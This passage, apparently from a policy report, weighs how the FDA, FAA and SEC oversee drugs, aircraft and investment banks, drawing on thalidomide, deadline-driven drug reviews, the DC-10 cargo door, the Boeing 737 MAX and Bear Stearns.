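The calculation depends heavily on the predicted 41 drugs a year. The number of new compounds had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed. Peltzman attributed that fall to market conditions, and his equation predicted a recovery. If companies had instead run out of easy discoveries, or if thalidomide had made them more cautious, some of the later shortfall would have happened anyway. Peltzman partly addressed this by comparing the United States with Britain. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new compounds as Britain in 1960–61 but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71. A worldwide shortage of discoveries would not explain why the United States fell so far behind, so the law probably caused much of the decline.

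Peltzman's estimate of the benefits is weaker. Many patients recover without treatment, so a doctor may prescribe a useless drug for years and believe that it works. Steady sales are therefore poor evidence that a drug is effective, which is why controlled trials are needed. The American Medical Association's ratings, which Peltzman also used, suggest that the 1962 law improved the mix of drugs. The association classed 16 of 80 drugs from 1960–62 as possibly ineffective or no better than a cheaper alternative, compared with 9 of 94 from 1964–70. A difference this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time. The law also led to a review of older drugs, and by 1984 the FDA had judged about 1,000 of some 3,400 products ineffective. Many were combinations of existing drugs, a group that Peltzman left out of most of his estimates.

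The study also leaves out safety. Peltzman examined unusually harmful and unusually beneficial drugs in a companion work, and reported that including them made the law look worse. But an average over a few years is weak evidence about very rare disasters. A law could cost patients $400 million in most years and still be worthwhile if it occasionally prevented a catastrophe.

Another economist, Casey Mulligan, returned to the question with newer evidence in *Peltzman Revisited* (2022). In 2017, the government eased the barriers to making generic drugs, which are cheaper copies of existing medicines. More companies then entered the market and prices fell. Mulligan estimated that the benefits of this competition outweigh the harm from reduced innovation. He also found unprecedented net benefits from the accelerated approval of COVID-19 vaccines in 2020, which improved health and helped the economy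 recover. He argued that a slow FDA can expose people to more danger, because patients waiting for an approved treatment turn to unapproved ones that may be unsafe or useless.

These cases are a stronger argument for faster decisions than for removing the FDA's veto. A generic drug copies a medicine that has already passed its trials, so delaying it protects patients less than delaying a new compound does. The vaccine makers had tested their products on tens of thousands of volunteers before the FDA allowed general use.

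### Would the 1962 law have stopped thalidomide?

*Two Thalidomide Disasters* (Hooper and Henderson, 2024) reports that thalidomide harmed more than 10,000 babies, mainly in Europe and Australia, but only 12 in the United States. When news of the harm arrived from abroad, the FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, was still asking the American company for more information, and the agency had not rejected the drug.

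Hooper and Henderson argue that Congress drew the wrong lesson from thalidomide. The drug worked as a sedative, so requiring proof of effectiveness would not have kept it off the market. It was unsafe, and the FDA could already have rejected it for that reason under the 1938 law. They also cite two drug researchers who doubt that the trials required after 1962 would have revealed the danger, because laboratories did not commonly use the strain of rodent that would have shown it and trials were too small to detect such rare harm.

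The 1962 law's requirement that drugs be proven effective mostly addressed a different problem from thalidomide, but other parts of the law did address how that drug had reached Americans. As Peltzman notes, its maker gave it to doctors for experimental use, which the government barely supervised. The law put such experiments under FDA control. It also removed the time limit after which a drug could go on sale unless the FDA acted, so a reviewer with doubts no longer had to keep finding an application incomplete to block the drug.

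Kelsey's role is also disputed. Hooper and Henderson repeat, second-hand, a former colleague's story that she had lost some of the company's papers and asked for more information partly to hide it. They also quote an account in which she had good scientific reasons to wait, because the file contained mostly anecdotes and testimonials and nobody had checked whether the rats in the safety tests absorbed the drug. On either account, delay protected Americans because people in other countries took the drug first. It would not have protected anyone if every country had waited, or if the first use anywhere had caused irreversible harm worldwide.

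Hooper and Henderson propose that the FDA keep checking drugs for safety but stop requiring proof that they work. They point out that more than one in five outpatient prescriptions are already for uses the FDA has not approved. But officials can't always judge whether a drug is safe enough without knowing whether it works. A risk of heart damage may be acceptable in a drug that cures cancer, but not in one that does nothing. Hooper and Henderson also blame the 1962 law that introduced the effectiveness requirement for much of the rise in the cost of developing a drug, from $179 million in the 1970s to $2.56 billion in the 2000s and early 2010s, after inflation. Since the requirement was in force throughout, other causes must have contributed to that fourteenfold increase.

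### Reputation as a source of power

A refusal can cost a drug company billions of dollars, which gives it a strong reason to fight the agency. Yet companies have usually complied. In *Reputation and Power* (2010), the Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter attributes this to the FDA's power, which he says comes partly from what doctors, scientists, patients, politicians and companies believe about the agency.

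The thalidomide case made Kelsey a national heroine and gave the FDA a reputation for protecting the public. Politicians who attacked the agency could appear to be defending dangerous drugs. Companies expected to deal with the same officials for decades, so they had reason to stay on good terms. They also benefited from the agency's strictness, because doctors were more willing to prescribe a drug that had passed a demanding review. The FDA's reputation also let it influence how scientists think about evidence. For example, the three phases of human trials became standard far beyond the United States.

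Reputation also affects which mistakes officials fear most. If the FDA approves a harmful drug, newspapers can name the victims. Patients who die while a good drug is under review are harder to identify, so their deaths usually attract less attention. This gives officials a reason to be too cautious, unless patient groups or investors draw equal attention to delays.

Carpenter's evidence is mainly historical, and it is hard to separate the effect of the FDA's reputation from the effect of its legal veto. But his account suggests that a new agency with the same legal powers would have less influence at first, and that an agency can lose power without any change in the law.

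### Deadlines and overstretched reviewers

The FDA took an average of 33 months to review a drug in 1991, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, and 19 months by 2001. Congress had passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act in 1992. Under the Act, companies pay fees that the FDA uses to hire reviewers and meet deadlines. The FDA negotiates its targets with the industry every five years, as American Action Forum's *Primer* explains, so companies help decide how quickly their regulator must work.

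Carpenter, Bowers and colleagues (2007), in *Deadline Effects in Regulatory Drug Review*, describe the incentives this created. The first targets required the FDA to review 90% of standard applications within 12 months. If it fell short, Congress might not renew the programme, which paid for much of the agency's staff. Officials therefore had a strong reason to finish a review before the 12 months ran out, but much less reason to hurry afterwards, because the drug could no longer count towards the target. Carpenter and colleagues predicted that approvals would cluster just before the deadline.

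Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn tested whether this pressure also made reviews worse. Their 2008 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, summarised in Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?*, used approval times for new drugs from 1950 to 2004. Once the 1992 law was in force, the FDA's rate of approvals was 3.4 times as high during the final two months of a drug's review period as earlier or later in the review. Approvals had not clustered in this way in the previous four decades.

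Drugs approved in those two months were later three times as likely as others to leave the market, twice as likely to lose one or more dosage forms, and two to seven times as likely to receive a "black box" warning, the most serious kind. According to *News Briefs*, one of these drugs was Vioxx, a painkiller whose maker withdrew it in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. The researchers checked whether the drugs were riskier from the start, and found that they were no more likely than others to be the first of their type, to need advice from an outside committee, or to treat conditions that often put people in hospital.

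KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that Carpenter's original analysis found safety problems in 14% of drugs approved near the deadline and 3% of the others. The FDA criticised the data, and Carpenter admitted to missing four or five black box warnings, though he said the FDA had missed many too. In the revised analysis, the figure for the others rose to 5%, and the link remained. Since 5% of the 226 other drugs is only about 11, a few errors can change the size of the effect considerably.

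The researchers also could not assign drugs to deadlines at random. Reviewers may approve simple applications early and spend longer on difficult ones, so approvals near the deadline would include more of the difficult drugs even if all the reviews were equally careful. The sharp change after 1992 makes it hard to dismiss the deadlines' effect on timing, but their effect on safety is less certain. Psychiatric Times reports that Carpenter and his co-authors recommended more staff and less reliance on deadlines, which they thought would keep reviews just as fast without the added risk.

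### Weaker power after sale

Once a drug is on sale, the company has less reason to test it quickly. Since 1992 the FDA has been able to grant "accelerated approval" to drugs for serious diseases based on early signs, such as a shrinking tumour, that are likely to predict a benefit. In return, the company must usually run a further trial to confirm that patients live longer or feel better. But the company is already earning money from the drug, and a failed trial could end its sales.

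*The Scale of Prolonged Uncertainty* (2026) found that overdue confirmatory trials were still common in January 2026. Excluding drugs for infectious diseases, each affected treatment had from about 334 eligible patients, for a rare cancer, to as many as 36,500, for a type of lung cancer. These patients and their doctors must decide whether to use a drug without knowing whether it helps.

The problem extends beyond accelerated approval. Hilzenrath (2026), in *The FDA requires follow-up studies for drugs and devices*, found hundreds of required studies behind schedule. Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA finds most postmarketing requirements, commitments progressing on schedule*, writes that the FDA's own report found most manufacturers met their obligations in fiscal year 2024. Both can be true because the FDA has ordered so many studies that a minority can amount to hundreds.

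Removing a drug is also slow if the company resists. In 2011 the FDA granted accelerated approval to Makena, a drug intended to prevent premature birth. A confirmatory trial found no benefit in 2019, but the FDA did not complete the withdrawal until 2023. More recently the agency asked Amgen to withdraw Tavneos, a treatment for a rare disease, and Amgen declined. Citeline's *Post-Marketing Regulation & Studies* notes that the refusal could force the FDA to use its formal removal process.

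A company loses sales while the FDA waits for evidence to approve a drug, but it can keep selling an approved drug while the FDA builds a case for withdrawing it. In 2022, Congress moved part of the burden back onto companies by letting the FDA require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval.

### The FDA in 2025 and 2026

The FDA kept its legal powers over new drugs in 2025 but lost staff. That April, the government announced cuts of about 3,500 FDA jobs (Eglovitch, 2025, *FDA’s drug and biologics centers report steep drop in headcount*). Other employees retired or resigned. The FDA's *Center for Drug Evaluation and Research & Center for Biologics Evaluation* hiring tables show the effect on the two centres that review medicines.

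| Date | Staff at the drug centre | Staff at the centre for vaccines and other biological products |
|---|---|---|
| Start of fiscal year 2025 (October 2024) | 6,044 | 1,373 |
| End of fiscal year 2025 (September 2025) | 4,951 | 1,149 |
| End of December 2025 | 4,888 | 1,122 |

Together the centres lost 18% of their staff in one fiscal year, so each remaining employee would have to do over 20% more work to keep up. The drug centre hired more people in early 2026, but departures outnumbered hires (Pink Sheet, *US FDA’s CDER, CBER Continue Hiring Staff, But More Continue To Leave*). The FDA still had more than 1,000 open jobs in November 2026 (Bilodeau 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*).

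The number of vacancies understates the loss of experience. PharmaVoice reports that many managers with decades of service took early retirement. It also notes that experts have traditionally accepted lower pay than in industry for the prestige and stability of FDA jobs. If the agency becomes less prestigious or less stable, it will struggle to replace them.

The FDA's leadership has also changed repeatedly. Commissioner Marty Makary resigned in 2026, and in November the White House withdrew its nominee to replace him. Sara Brenner was then named acting commissioner, and some analysts expect the agency to have no permanent head for the rest of President Trump's term (Gardner, 2026, *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner*).

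Approval policy has also been unsettled. Makary had launched a voucher programme that promised very fast reviews for drugs that served national priorities. Al-Faruque (2025) reported in *This Week* that FDA staff worried it could become political. By November 2026 the agency had quietly shelved the programme, according to Liu (2026) in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*. The FDA had also been accepting less evidence for some time. More than two-thirds of the new drugs it approved in 2024 relied on a single study, according to Stanford research covered in KFF Health News' *Many New Drugs Were Approved After Just One Study, Analysis Finds* (2026). Relying on one study makes approval quicker, but it means nobody has independently confirmed the result.

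So far the staff losses have had little visible effect on the speed of major reviews. The FDA's performance report shows that it met all ten of its review targets for applications from fiscal year 2024 and was meeting eight of ten for 2025, with all novel drug reviews on time. The FDA Group's *FDA Drug Reviews Held Steady in 2025 Despite Historic Staffing Losses* summarises an analysis of 53 novel drugs approved in 2025, only two of which took more than 12 months after the FDA accepted them for review. But in a broader count that included new uses of existing drugs, 78% of approvals in the second half of 2025 came on time, compared with the usual 85–90%.

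Work without a prominent deadline shows more signs of strain. In BioCentury's *FDA staffing exodus degrading oversight* (2025), eight leaders of companies and institutions said that contact with the FDA had become slower and its advice on early and mid-stage trials worse. Most of BioCentury's sources spoke anonymously and have an interest in faster service, so this is weak evidence. But an agency short of staff would plausibly protect its deadlines first. Poor advice in 2025 may lead to badly designed trials whose results reach the FDA only several years later.

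Meeting deadlines is also weak evidence that the reviews are careful. If Carpenter and his co-authors are right, an overstretched agency can decide on time by checking less, and the resulting safety problems take years to appear. Vioxx was on the market for five years before its maker withdrew it.

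## What does aviation show about relying on the industry's own engineers?

FDA reviewers judge evidence that drug companies produce. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has a similar veto over new aircraft, but it lets manufacturers' own employees judge much of the evidence, a practice called delegation. US airlines became very safe while the FAA relied on delegation, but critics blame it for the FAA's approval of the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed within five months.

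### How an airliner gets approved

A new airliner needs three kinds of FAA certificate: a type certificate for the design, a production certificate for the factory, and an airworthiness certificate for each finished aircraft. For a type certificate, the manufacturer and the FAA agree on which safety rules apply and how the company will show that it meets them. The company then runs analyses, ground tests and flight tests, and someone has to check the results against the rules. If a fault appears later, the FAA can issue an airworthiness directive, a binding order to inspect the aircraft, modify it or fly it differently.

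A company that updates an old design can apply for an amended type certificate, and the review then focuses on what has changed. The 737 MAX was the 12th variation on a model that the FAA first certified in 1967. The narrower review saves a great deal of work, but the FAA needs to know which changes matter.

The FAA has delegated some checking for more than 50 years, and has delegated more as aircraft have become more complex, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Under a programme the FAA created in 2005, a manufacturer runs a unit of its own employees, called authorised representatives, who decide on the agency's behalf whether designs comply with the rules. The manufacturer still pays their salaries. Aviation authorities in other countries delegate work too.

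The FAA would need specialists in engines, structures, electronics and software to do all the checking itself, and enough of them to handle several new aircraft at once. Aviation has more public auditing staff than medical devices or securities ratings, but the FAA is still short of engineers. Insurance Journal's *Federal Aviation Safety Oversight Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog* (2021) reports that the Transportation Department's inspector general found the FAA struggling with limited engineering resources two years after the second MAX crash. The shortage is partly a political choice, because Congress could charge manufacturers for more FAA engineers, as it charges drug companies for more FDA reviewers.

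### Why flying became safer

The FAA told Congress in *Status of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2019) that the risk of a fatal commercial aviation accident in the United States had fallen by 94% since 1997. In the previous ten years, one airline passenger had died across more than 90 million flights. This period of few deaths ended in January 2025, when an airliner and an army helicopter collided over Washington, killing 67 people.

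Certification can explain only part of this record, because airlines with much worse records fly the same aircraft. Lion Air, an Indonesian airline that built its business around the Boeing 737, was on the European Union's list of banned airlines from 2007 to 2016. The FAA's figure also leaves out the two MAX crashes because they happened abroad, even though the FAA had certified the aircraft.

Accident investigation may be another cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is independent of the FAA, so its investigators do not have to defend the FAA's earlier decisions. It publishes the causes of accidents and recommends changes but cannot order them. Time's *The Great DC-10 Mystery* reported in 1974 that only about half of the design changes the NTSB recommended became airworthiness directives.

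Confidential reporting can reveal a danger before anyone dies. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had nearly hit the same mountain six weeks earlier. United had warned its own pilots, but no system passed the warning to other airlines. Since 1976, NASA has collected reports of such incidents from pilots, controllers and mechanics, and removed their names. The FAA generally does not penalise people for unintentional violations that they report within ten days. This is a weak instrument, but it can uncover mistakes that no inspector would have seen. It cannot show how common a danger is, because many people who see one may not report it.

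Engines also became more reliable, and new equipment warned pilots when they were too close to the ground or other aircraft. Regulators made some of this equipment compulsory, so its benefits are partly due to regulation. Airlines also have their own reasons to avoid crashes, which destroy expensive aircraft and frighten customers, and their pilots share the passengers' risk.

All these changes overlapped, so the fall in the accident rate cannot show how much each contributed. Individual accidents are better evidence of where a particular safeguard failed.

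### The DC-10 cargo door

The cargo doors of the McDonnell Douglas DC-10 opened outwards, so the air pressure inside the aircraft pushed against them in flight. An electric motor closed the latches, and a handle then moved lock pins into place behind them and closed a small vent. If the pins were not in place, the vent was supposed to stay open and keep the aircraft from holding pressure. According to Time's *Debacle of the DC-10*, a cargo door blew off during certification tests in 1970, and the FAA ordered the company to correct the problem.

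On 12 June 1972, a ground worker in Detroit had trouble closing the rear cargo door of an American Airlines DC-10 and forced the handle with his knee. The door came off at 11,750 feet near Windsor, Ontario. Pressure in the hold dropped at once, and the cabin floor above it partly collapsed onto the cables that controlled the tail. The pilots landed by varying engine thrust, and all 67 people on board survived. The NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report, American Airlines, Inc., McDonnell Douglas DC-10-10, N103AA, near Windsor* (1973) describes tests in which about 120 pounds of force closed the handle without engaging the locking pins. Forcing the handle this way could also turn off the cockpit warning light.

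Within a month, the NTSB recommended that the FAA require a lock that could not appear closed unless the pins were engaged, and vents between the cabin and the hold so that losing a door would not collapse the floor.

The FAA had drafted an airworthiness directive but never issued it. Design News' *Designed for Disaster* (2009) recounts that the FAA's administrator, John Shaffer, spoke to the president of McDonnell Douglas's Douglas division, and the two agreed that the company would instead send airlines "service bulletins", which recommended modifications but did not legally require them. Shaffer told the NTSB that every operator was checking its doors and would make the first modifications within 300 flying hours. He later argued that a bulletin was as effective as a directive, but Time cites congressional records showing that several aircraft were still unmodified eight months later.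 After Windsor, an engineer at a subcontractor had also warned about the design in writing, but his employer did not pass the warning on.

On 3 March 1974, the rear cargo door of a Turkish Airlines DC-10 came off soon after it left Paris. The cabin floor, which was more heavily loaded than in the American Airlines aircraft, collapsed and left the pilots unable to regain control. All 346 people on board died. One of the 1972 bulletins had called for a metal plate to stop anyone from forcing the handle. McDonnell Douglas's records showed that the aircraft had the plate, but investigators found it missing. The lock pins and the switch for the warning light were also out of adjustment.

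The FAA issued a binding order three days after the crash. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation(s) A-74-27 thru A-74-29* (1974) describes the order as the FAA's first mandatory action on the door, 21 months after Windsor.

In its own account of the accident, the FAA says it is unclear whether an order in 1972 would have saved the aircraft, because the records wrongly showed that the modifications were complete. The answer probably depends on what the order required. The 1974 order at first made the 1972 bulletins compulsory, and the NTSB replied that the door could still be closed wrongly even with those changes. The FAA then required a redesigned lock, which McDonnell Douglas had described in a bulletin in October 1973. A 1972 order that merely repeated the bulletins might have left the Turkish aircraft with the same missing plate. Requiring what the NTSB recommended would have had a much better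 chance of saving it, although the FAA might have had to restrict flights until the new lock was ready.

A binding order can also lead officials to check whether airlines have obeyed it. The FAA inspected DC-10s for compliance in 1974, though after 346 deaths it might have done so anyway. It did not review the cargo doors of other aircraft until 1989, when a door came off a United Airlines 747 and nine passengers died. A similar incident had occurred on a Pan Am 747 two years earlier.

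The FAA has since used its powers more forcefully. After an engine and the structure holding it came off an MD-11 during take-off in 2025, the FAA prohibited all MD-11s from flying until operators had inspected them and made any necessary repairs (*Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes*).

### The 737 MAX

FAA officials knew about the DC-10's fault and chose a weak response, so delegation was not the main failure in that case. In the 737 MAX case, Boeing employees knew important facts that the FAA did not.

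Boeing was under pressure to compete with a new Airbus model and wanted airlines to be able to move their 737 pilots to the MAX without simulator training. The MAX's larger engines affected its stability in some conditions, so Boeing added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS relied on only one at a time. If that sensor failed, MCAS could repeatedly push the nose down during normal flight.

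The House committee's investigation shows how little of what Boeing knew reached the FAA.

| Date | What happened at Boeing | What reached the FAA |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | In a simulator, a test pilot took over 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted activation of MCAS and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. | The committee found no evidence that any of the four authorised representatives who knew of the test told the FAA. |
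| 2013 | Employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, to avoid extra certification work and pilot training. An authorised representative agreed. | The committee found no evidence that the representative told the FAA. |
| 2016 | An authorised representative raised concerns about faulty sensor data and repeated activations. | The representative did not tell the FAA. |
| March 2016 | Managers approved a redesign that let MCAS move the tail further at low speeds. | Hours later, FAA officials agreed to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. They did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash. |

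Some of these omissions broke no rule, because authorised representatives had no general duty to report such concerns. Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, according to HSToday's summary of a 2021 audit by the Transportation Department's inspector general. But the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first accident.

On 28 October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit worked out how to cut power to the part of the tail MCAS was moving, and the crew landed safely. The captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log but not this solution. The next day, another crew countered MCAS more than 20 times on the same aircraft before it crashed, killing all 189 people on board.

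On 7 November, the FAA issued an emergency directive telling pilots how to respond if the aircraft pushed its own nose down. A draft had mentioned MCAS, but the FAA deleted the reference. Boeing described the system to airlines three days later, after many of them had asked for more information. Unlike the DC-10 bulletins, the directive was legally binding, but it left the dangerous software in place and relied on pilots to counteract it in time.

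In December the FAA estimated that leaving the software unchanged would result in 15.4 fatal accidents over about 45 years, or about one every three years, for an expected fleet of 4,800 aircraft (Marco Eagle, *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes*, 2019). The FAA let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, which a Boeing official had told pilots might take about six weeks.

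This decision was less reckless than the FAA's estimate of 15 crashes makes it seem, because only about 400 of the 4,800 aircraft were in service by then. If the risk is spread evenly over the aircraft and years, the estimate implies about a 1% chance of another crash in the next four months. But within those four months, on 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after another sensor failure, killing all 157 people on board. The FAA may have been very unlucky, but more likely it had badly underestimated the risk.

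The analysis was particularly weak on how pilots would react. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's top safety official, told the House committee that relying on one sensor had not seriously concerned him because the design assumed that pilots would intervene. The inspector general found that the FAA's guidance on assessing risk after an accident was a decade old and that engineers lacked the data to quantify human reactions, according to AVweb's *DOT's Third FAA Review Suggests 'Lessons Learned' From 737 Max*. The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment* reports that an expert panel for the National Academies of Sciences recommended 13 improvements to the FAA's risk assessment method. The FAA declined to discuss its December 2018 estimate with the panel.

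The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March, after China, the EU and Canada had acted. According to AVweb, the inspector general found that the FAA had waited for more detailed data and had not overridden its staff's recommendations. As with drugs, regulators can refuse to approve a product for lack of evidence, but after approval a lack of evidence helps to keep it in use.

### The reforms of 2020 and Boeing's authority since

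Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The Act requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including software that can act without a pilot's command. It also restricts the FAA's delegation of certification for the most important design features and gives the agency more control over who becomes an authorised representative.

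The FAA has been slow to carry out parts of the law. It had 60 days to issue a policy on appeals against certification decisions, but the final policy took effect only in January 2023, according to the Senate Commerce Committee. The DOT Office of Inspector General's 2021 audit, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, made 14 recommendations, all of which the FAA accepted. The auditors said it was unclear whether the FAA's oversight of Boeing's representatives could identify future high-risk problems.

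The FAA's oversight of Boeing's factories was also weak. On 5 January 2024, a panel that filled an unused door opening blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight. The FAA audited Boeing, gave it 90 days to produce a plan and stopped it from increasing production of the MAX, according to the FAA's *Updates on Boeing 737-9 MAX Aircraft*. That October, the DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) concluded that the processes were not effective. FAA policy required just 18 audits a year for all of Boeing and its suppliers, according to the Anchorage Daily News' *FAA's failing system of monitoring Boeing blasted by federal watchdog* (2024). The FAA exceeded this minimum from 2021 to 2023, but it did not make sure that Boeing solved the problems with its suppliers.

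In 2025 the FAA began to return some authority to Boeing. The FAA had taken over issuing airworthiness certificates for new MAX aircraft in 2019 and for the larger 787 in 2022. In May it renewed Boeing's delegation programme for three years, and in September it let Boeing's representatives issue some of these certificates again, alternating weeks with FAA inspectors. In October it allowed Boeing to raise MAX production from 38 to 42 aircraft a month.

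Issuing certificates in alternate weeks lets the FAA compare its inspectors' findings with those of Boeing's representatives. A large difference would suggest that the representatives were missing defects or ignoring them. But the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million that September. It alleged that a Boeing employee had pressed a representative to approve a MAX so that the company could deliver it on time, although the representative believed the plane did not meet the standards. The alleged violations took place between September 2023 and February 2024, after the 2020 reforms.

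The FAA also lost staff in February 2025, when the government dismissed nearly 400 of the agency's probationary employees. The transportation secretary said none were air traffic controllers or critical safety personnel, but a union representing FAA workers said the cuts would add to the burden on those who remained.

### Expertise and conflicts of interest

Supporters of delegation argue that the people who design an aircraft understand it best, and the MAX case partly supports them. In 2015 one of Boeing's authorised representatives asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, the fault that contributed to both crashes. An FAA engineer who knew less about the aircraft might not have thought to ask. Delegation also has a long history, and US airlines became much safer while the FAA was using it.

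But this expertise helps the FAA only if the experts tell it what they find. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of the authorised representatives who responded said they had perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. People who felt pressured may have been more likely to respond, so the true shares could be lower. Still, the results are consistent with the later allegation about the delayed MAX, and researchers have found similar conflicts in experiments on auditors paid by the firms they audit.

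Fines gave Boeing little reason to reduce this pressure. In 2015 it settled 13 FAA enforcement investigations, some of which had found representatives promoting the company's interests. It paid $12 million and risked another $24 million if it broke the agreement. Even the combined $36 million was less than 0.05% of Boeing's gross profits from 2010 to 2015, which exceeded $80 billion. The FAA had not imposed any of the additional penalties by June 2019, although the Washington Post reported that Boeing had failed to meet some of its obligations.

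Moving all the checks to the FAA would not remove the industry's influence. The House committee found that FAA managers had sided with Boeing against their own technical experts on the MAX's rudder cables and the 787's lightning protection. In a 2020 draft survey of FAA safety staff, 43% of respondents thought the agency delegated too much, and 49% believed it would not address safety concerns or incidents. Both parties raised complaints. Democratic staff wrote the House report, and a Senate Commerce Committee investigation under a Republican chairman found that Boeing had improperly influenced FAA simulator tests of pilots' reactions to an MCAS failure while the agency was deciding whether to let the MAX fly again.

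The evidence is stronger for limiting delegation than for ending it. Company engineers can run tests and check routine details, while the FAA keeps control of new systems that could cause a crash. Representatives should also be required to report serious doubts directly to the FAA, and be protected from managers who want them to stay quiet. But the FAA can divide the work this way only if it has enough engineers of its own to recognise a system like MCAS as dangerous, even when the manufacturer describes it as a minor change.

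## What does financial regulation show about supervision and voluntary oversight?

The FAA relies on company engineers to tell it what they know. US financial regulators learn about firms in two other ways. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) mostly makes companies publish information and takes them to court if they mislead investors. Bank supervisors read a bank's confidential records and can order changes before anyone has lost money. From 2004 to 2008, the SEC also tried to supervise the largest investment banks this way, but it had few staff and could do so only as long as the banks agreed.

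### Disclosure and bank supervision

A company that sells shares to the public must publish audited accounts and describe its main risks. SEC staff review its filings at least once every three years and write to the company if something important seems to be missing. If the company has deceived investors, the SEC can sue it. The SEC does not judge whether the shares are a good investment, and it generally cannot stop a company from taking large risks that it has disclosed. Christopher Cox, then the SEC's chairman, called the commission "first and foremost" a law enforcement agency in his *Testimony Concerning Turmoil in U.S. Credit Markets* (2008).

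If enough depositors withdraw their money at once, a bank can fail within days and endanger other banks. Prosecution afterwards is a poor way to protect people from such a failure, so supervisors inspect banks regularly, and some examiners work at the largest banks all year. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) describes how examiners review loans, meet managers and rate the bank from 1 (best) to 5. A poor rating makes deposit insurance more expensive and can block a merger.

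*The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2016) lists what supervisors can do about a problem at a bank. Supervisors usually start with a confidential demand that the bank fix the problem by a certain date. If the bank does not, they can issue a public order, restrict its growth or dividends, or fine it. This escalation is close to the enforcement pyramid. But because most demands are secret, depositors and investors cannot tell whether supervisors are being too lenient.

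### The SEC's voluntary programme

In the early 2000s, no US agency supervised the parent companies of five large investment banks: Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley. The SEC oversaw only their brokerage subsidiaries. The European Union was about to restrict foreign financial groups that had no supervisor for the whole group. In 2004 the SEC offered to become that supervisor through its Consolidated Supervised Entity programme.

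The banks joined to avoid the European restrictions and to let their brokerages use their own mathematical models to calculate how much capital they needed. Capital is a firm's assets minus its debts, or how much it can lose before it is insolvent. In return, the parent companies let the SEC inspect their books, reported regularly on their finances and promised to meet standards for capital and cash. The SEC gave up its standard capital rule for these brokerages to get the banks to agree, so the programme replaced an existing rule as well as adding a weak instrument.

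The SEC Office of Inspector General's *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008) describes in detail how the programme worked. About 13 people monitored the banks, in teams of three, and another seven were responsible for inspections. The inspection office had no head. In March 2007 Cox moved inspections of the parent companies to another part of the SEC, and 18 months later the new inspectors had not completed any. The SEC had also admitted four of the five banks to the programme before finishing their initial inspections.

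Bear Stearns, the smallest of the five, collapsed in March 2008 when lenders stopped renewing its loans. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, helped finance the firm's sale to JPMorgan Chase. The inspector general found that SEC staff had known about several of Bear Stearns's weaknesses.

| What the SEC knew or could have found out | What it did |
|---|---|
| Bear Stearns' mortgage investments had been growing for years and sometimes exceeded the bank's own limits | Made no effort to limit them |
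| Its assets were about 33 times its capital | Did not ask it to borrow less |
| Its mortgage risk team was short of staff and, at times, of expertise | Missed chances to press for improvements |
| Its annual report of February 2007 left questions about its risky "subprime" mortgages | Asked for details after seven and a half months, then let the bank take four more months to reply |

SEC staff finished reviewing the reply in April 2008, after Bear Stearns collapsed. They had also let the banks' internal auditors do work that the programme's rules assigned to outside auditors.

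Yet Bear Stearns had met the programme's requirements throughout. In early March 2008 it had $21 billion in cash and assets that it could sell quickly, more than four times what the SEC required. The SEC had assumed that a bank could always borrow against good collateral and that a crisis would unfold over a year. Since 2006, Bear Stearns had been planning for a 60-day crisis in which it might lose access to such loans. A larger staff enforcing the same requirements would not have corrected the SEC's assumptions, although experts might have noticed that the bank's own plans were more realistic.

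The inspector general did not try to establish why Bear Stearns collapsed, and found no specific evidence that the SEC's failings contributed to the collapse. By late September, Lehman Brothers was bankrupt, Merrill Lynch had agreed to a sale, and Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley were becoming bank holding companies under the Federal Reserve. Cox closed the programme, saying in his *Statement of Chairman Cox on IG Reports Regarding CSE Program* (2008) that "voluntary regulation does not work." He argued that the banks' freedom to leave had weakened the SEC's authority from the start.

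Cox had a point, since officials told the inspector general that it was hard to impose tougher requirements on banks that could withdraw. But leaving would have cost a bank its favourable capital treatment and exposed it to the European restrictions, so the SEC had some bargaining power. The inspector general's expert found no sign that officials had pressed Bear Stearns, even informally, to raise more capital before March 2008. Cox also had an interest in blaming the law, because he was responsible for how the SEC had staffed and run the programme.

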